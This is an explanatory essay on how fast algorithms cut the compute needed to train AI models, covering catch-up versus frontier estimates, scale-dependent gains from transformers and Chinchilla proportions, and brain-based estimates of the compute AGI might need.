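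The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on another capability index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, while an average that gives more weight to the levels he trusted more shows a 57-fold fall. After taking other studies into account, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

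Scher measured catch-up progress, the rate at which developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what the methods of 2023 would have achieved with the compute budgets of 2025. Almost nobody runs that experiment at full size, so researchers usually extrapolate from small runs.

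Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated and used 3% as much training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though the small model could not have existed without the large one. Distillation doesn't help a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model. On the other hand, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods could matter more there than for followers.

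The compute needed to match last year's capability therefore falls faster than the compute needed to train a competitive model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model is a reasoning model, so it uses more compute each time someone runs it, which offsets some of the savings from training.

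Critics of the analysis attributed its highest figures to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which are reputed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the starting compute figure is too high, and progress looks very fast when an efficient model follows. When Scher repeated the calculation without either model, the weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the two models inflate the average but are not the main reason for the high result.

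The critics have a point about Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. Methods cannot have improved that much in a week, so the gap reflects a difference between the two companies. It would be more informative to report separate rates for catching up with inefficient and efficient leaders.

### How the two methods go wrong

Scher's approach of drawing lines through the models trained with the least compute requires few assumptions, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models. One of his lines shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues tried the same approach on ten overlapping bands of capability, they found yearly falls of between 2- and 400-fold, with a median of about 10. They also give an example of how absurd the results can become. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed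 similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

Errors in the compute estimates make this worse. The lines pass through the model that used the least compute at each level, so a single bad underestimate can set the trend. Many leading closed models are missing because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they took.

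Statistical models such as the one in the 2024 study use far more of the data, but the analyst must assume how compute, time and capability are related. The 2024 study assumed that methods improve at a constant exponential rate and that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who led the study of compute slowdowns, argued that the second assumption could seriously distort the results.

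Suppose one lab trains with ten times as much compute as another in the same year, and its model scores 0.5 higher. If 0.4 of that gain comes from compute and 0.1 from better methods, a fit that assumes both labs use equally good methods will attribute all 0.5 to compute. Suppose also that the best models' scores rise by 0.55 a year while their training compute grows fivefold. At the true value of 0.4 per tenfold increase in compute, compute explains 0.28 of the yearly gain and methods explain the other 0.27, which is equivalent to cutting the compute needed by a factor of 4.7. At the mistaken value of 0.5, methods appear to cut it by a factor of only 2.5.

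So if labs with more compute also have better methods, the fit underestimates progress. If the labs with the most compute have worse methods, as critics said of Meta and xAI, it overestimates progress. In the example, a lab whose methods put it 0.1 behind would make compute seem to add only 0.3 per tenfold increase, and methods would appear to cut the compute needed 14-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that Whitfill thought the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the 2024 study's rate. A ninth of the exponential rate of 0.99 would be a gain of only about 12% a year.

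Comparing models within a single family largely avoids this problem because one developer trained them all in the same way, which is why the Llama models were used. The drawback is that the sixfold estimate depends on 12 models from one company.

### Three estimates that seem to agree

Despite these problems, three well-known estimates are similar. In the 2024 study, the compute needed for training halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months. Gundlach and colleagues found that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of running a model of a given quality fell threefold each year, or by half every seven and a half months.

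Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the three figures measure different things and agree only by coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of using models, not of training them. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in that cost to developers distilling ever better large models into small ones. He thinks the eight-month figure mostly reflects the growth of training runs, because the advantage of transformers over older networks increases with scale.

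Amodei's fourfold figure may count some gains twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it connects more chips, then returns to 60% after its engineers improve the software. The company could reasonably record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outsider who sees many more chips running at the same 60% utilisation would count the whole increase as growth in compute. Multiplying that growth by the 1.5-fold gain would overstate effective compute.

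Byrnes also finds the fourfold annual rate implausible because it would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. This objection is weaker, because Amodei was not claiming that the current rate had held for seven years. He put the rate his team measured in 2020 at 1.68-fold a year and said it had probably sped up a lot since. Byrnes replies that even an accelerating rate would imply at least a 3,000-fold gain, which he still doubts.

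Byrnes estimates that the learning algorithm itself has improved in efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer, the Chinchilla correction, better data, software tuned to particular chips and techniques that let models handle long texts. He tested his account on nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six in this 600-fold drop. The remaining factor of 100, which includes better data, equals about 1.9-fold a year.

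Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his breakdown of the 600-fold drop is rough. But the two costs are real, and both are for training a model to the same capability. They imply a rate close to the one Hernandez and Brown found for images and well below most estimates for recent language models. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the rate for larger models could be higher.

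A company may calculate its internal figures in another way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and the next one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it estimates that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

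Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. These give a high figure if new methods work best in large training runs, because they compare methods at the larger 2026 budget. The company could instead train a model with the new methods on the 2025 budget. In his example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, a 2.5-fold gain. A forecaster who wants to know how far methods could advance while compute stays fixed should use the lower number.

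### A best guess, and new evidence from Anthropic

A contributor to several of these studies guesses in an Epoch AI newsletter post that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next. He also cites a comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much training compute but scores much lower on MMLU. That comparison implies a smaller gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

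| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Common capability scale, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Common capability scale, cheapest models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
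| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- or 57-fold | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Nearly all the ranges include a two- to fivefold annual fall in the compute needed, and the true rate for recent language models is unlikely to be much lower. The evidence for a tenfold or greater fall comes mainly from catch-up and from recent years, when developers relied heavily on distillation and reasoning, so it is not a safe assumption for anyone planning to build a competitive model.

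The rate may also have changed. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% later that year. Both changes roughly coincide with the shift to reasoning models. An average going back to 2012 could therefore understate the current rate, though the rate from the last two years may be too high to hold over the long run.

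This uncertainty matters most for forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether progress could then keep accelerating with no additional compute or human labour. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined.

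The latest evidence comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier. The 10^26 figure includes post-training compute, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

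About a year after Grok 4, Anthropic therefore trained more capable models with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 used. Part of that gap may again reflect differences between companies, since McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

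McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. A constant overestimate would have little effect on the efficiency studies, because it would cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. But if the overestimates have grown over time, the studies have attributed to compute some progress that came from better methods, and the true yearly gain in efficiency is larger than they found.

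## The view that better methods pay off mainly at large scale

The yearly efficiency gains that many researchers estimate would compound to enormous totals. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at a tenfold gain each year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers of broadly similar design. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, the visible differences, such as mixture-of-experts and newer forms of attention, seem unlikely to explain a factor of a million.

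One possible explanation is that a few methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A method might cut the compute needed by a factor of ten in a small run and by a factor of a thousand in a very large one. As budgets grew, such a method would have produced new savings every year without further invention. Much of the measured progress in methods would then depend on growing compute, and developers with small budgets would benefit little from it.

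### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study of language models implies for 2012 to 2023. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an alternative and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

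| Newer choice | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Lets a layer compute more than weighted sums | 1.17 |
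| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are at each point in training | Under 1.05 |

The combined gains were also smaller than the separate results suggest. Based on those results, undoing four of the changes at once, to approximate a 2017 transformer, should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the increase was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, which processes text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9 times.

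They attribute this to components being designed to work together. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines alone have improved. The exact factors depend on the method of comparison. Those above come from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the LSTM.

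Other studies suggest a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. These bring the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also found modest gains at a small scale, using models trained with the published recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, improvements to the model and its training procedure produced a 3.7-fold gain over the period, or about 24% a year.

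### Training the same designs at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They trained every model on the same web text with the same tokenizer, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

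The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Moving from the LSTM to the transformer therefore raised the exponent substantially, but the changes made since 2017 had little effect on it. The choice of optimiser also had little effect in a further set of runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

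### Why the gain grows with compute

Suppose the loss above the irreducible minimum is p/C^a for the old method and q/C^b for the new one, where C is training compute and p and q are constants. The exponents a and b here belong to the two methods and are unrelated to the a and b of the Chinchilla formula. If the old method needs compute C1 to reach a certain loss and the new one needs C2, then

p/C1^a = q/C2^b

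Solving for C2 gives

C2 = (q/p)^(1/b) × C1^(a/b)

and the compute-equivalent gain is

C1/C2 = (p/q)^(1/b) × C1^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C1 is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. The same gain can also be written in terms of the new method's compute:

C1/C2 = (p/q)^(1/a) × C2^(b/a − 1)

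The published fit gives p = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and q = 74.9 and b = 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer. A transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP has a loss about 2.82 above the minimum (74.9/(10^16)^0.089). The LSTM needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same loss (C1^0.067 = 39.7/2.82), so the gain is about 14. Since b/a − 1 is 0.328, every hundredfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.328, or about 4.5.

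| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. The others assume that both lines stay straight.

### From small experiments to a 3,360-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023 on the average trend. This is about 1/250 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer accounts for a factor of 352, training the transformer with better proportions for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6.

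Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total come from their logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the better proportions for 16%, together 88%. Other totals are also in circulation: a 2026 conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930-fold, and articles about the first version cite more than 20,000-fold because that version extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025.

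The factor of 3.7 comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes that developers first divided their compute between model size and text according to the Kaplan law, then switched to the Chinchilla law. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan law gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law, with its original constants, gives 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens. Putting both pairs into the Chinchilla law shows how much compute the Kaplan division wastes.

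The two rules agree at around 10^19 FLOP, so switching gains almost nothing there. The gain is a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23, and it keeps rising because the Kaplan rule moves further from the best proportions as compute grows. This happens without any change to the network. The figure of 3.7 is probably too high because the original constants came from a faulty fit. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, the same calculation gives about 2.3. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

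A total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the historical estimate they set out to explain. They suggest the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data and tokenizers, many small improvements they did not test, or errors in the exponents.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The last possibility is serious, because the largest experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP and the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude further. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, a change of only about 0.006, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP the same. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Because this range is so wide, the fairly close match between the central figure and the historical one is weak evidence that the total is right. The conclusion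 that the transformer and the better proportions made up most of the gain is more reliable, because it held throughout the range.

The LSTM's exponent is also hard to measure fairly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate carefully and checked that a two-layer network did worse than a single-layer one, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap with transformers or even change the exponent. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam, the usual optimiser.

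The LSTM could have been at a disadvantage because it learned from connections spanning at most 32 tokens during training, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each text. But 128 tokens is very short, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later parts of a text, so longer texts might have made the transformer look even better.

Other studies give this view some support. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets, and two earlier estimates at similar scales were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lower the line without making it steeper, but their language experiments compared only recurrent networks. The two findings about slope could both be right if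 most improvements don't change it but a few, such as the transformer, do.

Mixture-of-experts may also belong among the few methods whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points to two other studies in which its advantage does grow. One puts the gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2.

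Recent progress fits the theory less well. According to the post in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and better data is a more likely cause than methods that depend on scale. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they cover pretraining methods up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

### Progress depends on the starting point

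When a gain grows with compute, the yearly rate of progress depends on which old method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but otherwise identical. Compared with an LSTM, the models become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, they stay twice as efficient throughout, so the rate of progress is zero.

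The first result follows from the growth formula. Compute for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.328 is about 1.6. In the example, larger compute budgets therefore produce measured progress of roughly 60% a year without any new ideas.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a historical average as a forecast. An estimate that goes back to 2012 includes the growing advantage of transformers over networks that leading developers no longer use. Without the 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, the 3,360-fold total falls to about 9.5-fold, or about 45% a year from 2017 to 2023, not counting improvements in data. This rate is more useful to a developer who already trains transformers than the rate measured against LSTMs, though it depends on the same rough factors for proportions and mixture-of-experts.

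### What small developers gain, and what they can discover

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped large developers much more than small ones. They estimate that methods at a constant 10^16 FLOP improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would give over ten years.

That comparison exaggerates the problem for any real developer, since an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10^16 operations in 25 seconds. A run of 10^20 FLOP takes the same chip about three days, and at that scale transformers already have a 280-fold advantage over LSTMs according to the fitted lines. Small developers have gained a great deal from the transformer, though large ones have gained more. Counting only the loss above the irreducible minimum, a rival with a thousand times more compute would have a loss 37% lower if both used LSTMs and 46%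 lower if both used 2017-style transformers.

Discovering a method can also take less compute than using it at scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could confirm without training a model.

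Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The transformer's inventors could recognise its value at that scale because it already far outperformed the LSTM. The benefit of switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions was harder to spot, since a direct comparison at 10^19 FLOP would have shown almost no difference.

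Barnett's survey probably understates how much compute innovation takes. It counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. Those later tests can be decisive because many improvements look good in small runs but help less than expected in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5 and is cited in Epoch AI's newsletter. The survey also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few may account for most of the gain. The compute used for research is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount.

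Barnett concludes that legal limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. Forethought makes a compatible argument that limiting the size of training runs would still hold back capability for longer than many people expect, because new methods would save less compute in runs of limited size. But Forethought also thinks that if training runs keep growing, trying to suppress new methods will fail. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM so easily in a large run that someone would soon notice.

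### How a company measures its own progress

This dependence on scale matters most for forecasts that assume AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips stays constant. These forecasts often start from the historical rate of efficiency gains, part of which came from growing compute. Davidson illustrates the resulting overestimate with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who measures the gain at the larger scale would expect similar inventions to bring fourfold gains, but they would bring only 1.1-fold gains if compute stayed at 10^20 FLOP.

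Davidson thinks the error in companies' own figures is small, because companies probably compare each new model with their methods from a few months earlier. Compute grows much less in a few months than in a decade, and comparing with recent methods also avoids counting the transformer as new progress every year. In his example of a company that triples its training budget, the gain is 3.3-fold at the new budget and 2.5-fold at the old one, so the higher figure overstates progress at constant compute by a third. His numbers for mixture-of-experts imply an error of only 13% for the same tripling, if its advantage grows as a power of compute.

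Both examples are invented, so they show how the error arises but not how large it is in practice. The Epoch AI post expresses more concern, and describes runaway progress at constant compute as less likely than its author previously believed, though still possible. Forethought thinks the dependence on scale could make such progress more or less likely, because very large training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible.

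Companies could largely settle whether better methods pay off mainly at large scale by training small versions of their new models on last year's budgets and publishing the results. The loss curve that Kaplan released for Anthropic in December 2026 plots loss against time, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from larger budgets.

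## The view that a different kind of system could need far less compute

LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks that learn to predict text, but they follow different curves of loss against compute. A system that learned in some other way might follow a curve unrelated to either. Today's compute requirements would then apply to one family of designs and be weak evidence of how much compute intelligence requires in general.

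Steven Byrnes holds a strong version of this view. In a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He guesses that the right kind of system would need about one gaming graphics card to think at human speed, and that the same card could train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

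### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring. He regards it as one learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience. The instructions for building it have to fit in the small human genome, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists and that nobody has worked out what it is.

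One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely go undiscovered for long, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have a simple answer, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight were hard to find.

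How much compute a new design would save also depends on how much it differs from existing ones. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges past discoveries as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. The essay predicts that AGI will use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. A successor that branched off after the transformer might still need most of the compute that transformers need, but Byrnes expects one that branches off much earlier.

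### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

The brain shows that some compact design works. Estimating how much compute the brain needs requires translating the activity of nerve cells into arithmetic. The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts.

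Carlsmith tried four methods of estimating the compute needed to match the brain. One counts the brain's signals and estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of each. Another starts with the compute artificial systems use to imitate a part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the physical minimum energy for erasing information. The last, which he did not examine closely, uses the amount of communication within the brain.

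He gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and a signal passes through each about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Within this range, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100, is enough to do what the brain does. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at less than 10%. These are estimates of how much compute would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned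 towards low figures.

### Thirty years of thinking

Multiplying the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up gives something comparable to training compute. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The total is only as good as the estimate of speed.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Relative to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining |
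|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 1/350 |
| 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 1/3.5 |
| 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 29 times |
| 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^29 | 290,000 times |

At the central estimate, Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. If the brain instead runs at 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, its 30-year total is close to the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic gives as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models. On this comparison, language models could be extremely wasteful or about as efficient as people.

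The two kinds of training also produce different abilities. A language model can recall far more facts than any person and write in dozens of languages, while a person can learn to drive a car or run a business with little instruction. Nobody has defined a common level of capability at which to compare the two totals.

### Could one graphics card do it?

Carlsmith's central figure is too high for Byrnes's claim about training. Byrnes gives the speed of a gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take almost 400 years.

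Byrnes argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better estimate than 10^15, which lowers the maximum to 10^14 signals per second. He then allows one FLOP per signal instead of up to 100, partly because, on one plausible account, synapses do the equivalent of simple logical operations. This gives 10^14 FLOP per second, about the speed of the gaming card.

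Byrnes regards even this as a generous upper limit, because a computer could run the brain's learning algorithm directly without imitating the cells that carry it out. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, the processor in the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce the console's behaviour perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s ran imperfect imitations that played the same games well enough. Byrnes guesses that running the brain's algorithm directly might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100.

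The claim that one card could also do the training depends heavily on the guessed hundredfold saving. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP per second, the card would need about 36 years at full speed to get through 30 years of brain activity. A hundredfold saving cuts the total to 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take the card a little over four months. That matches Byrnes's expectation that training on a single consumer card might take many months, but he acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of 100. The argument that an AGI could run on one card is better supported, and he put the probability of that at 75%.

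Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, far less than its number of synapses suggests. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could read through the original 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, but 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card. Byrnes stands by his conclusion because he thinks most memories are dormant at any moment, so a program would rarely need to read all of them. Jacob Cannell argued that training would take around 1,000 graphics cards because of memory.

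Byrnes also assumes that learning takes little compute compared with thinking. Raising a person to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that person's work. He cites an estimate, apparently extrapolated from language models, that the equivalent ratio for AI systems is several hundred million. His only firm explanation for the gap is that the algorithms are different. If a brain-like system had the higher ratio, people could run it on a gaming graphics card, but only a few organisations could train it.

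### Evolution and other missing costs

A lifetime total leaves out the computation involved in evolution. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to include it in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that about 10^21 animals had been alive at any given time since the first nerve cells appeared, each computing on average about as fast as a nematode worm. That comes to roughly 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure.

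Almost nobody would need to repeat all of that, because engineers, unlike evolution, don't search blindly. Byrnes thinks the useful results are some choices of wiring and settings that a small team could find by trial and error. If evolution instead built a lot of specific knowledge into the brain, a computer starting from random settings would have to learn much of it during training. The lifetime total would then be much too low, by an amount nobody can yet estimate.

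Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%. She multiplied the estimate by about 1,000 because she expected AI systems to learn less efficiently than brains, and after further adjustments her median was about 10^28 FLOP. She gave 65% of the weight to estimates based on the neural networks of 2020, with medians from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP.

She had three main reasons for doubting the lifetime figure:

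- Neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.
- Human technology usually takes much more energy to manufacture than its natural counterpart.
- Companies could already afford 10^24 FLOP, since DeepMind had used about 10^23 to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. If so little compute were enough, someone should have succeeded.

Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the amount of data neural networks need is little guide to what a different kind of algorithm would need, and that companies cannot train with an algorithm nobody has invented. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. By his rough figures, a computer performing 10^15 FLOP per second draws about 200 kilowatts and a brain draws 20 watts, so the estimate already includes computers being 10,000 times less energy-efficient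 than brains. His reply is good on running the algorithm but weaker on learning, because researchers might find a version of the brain's algorithm that works but needs much more experience than a child gets.

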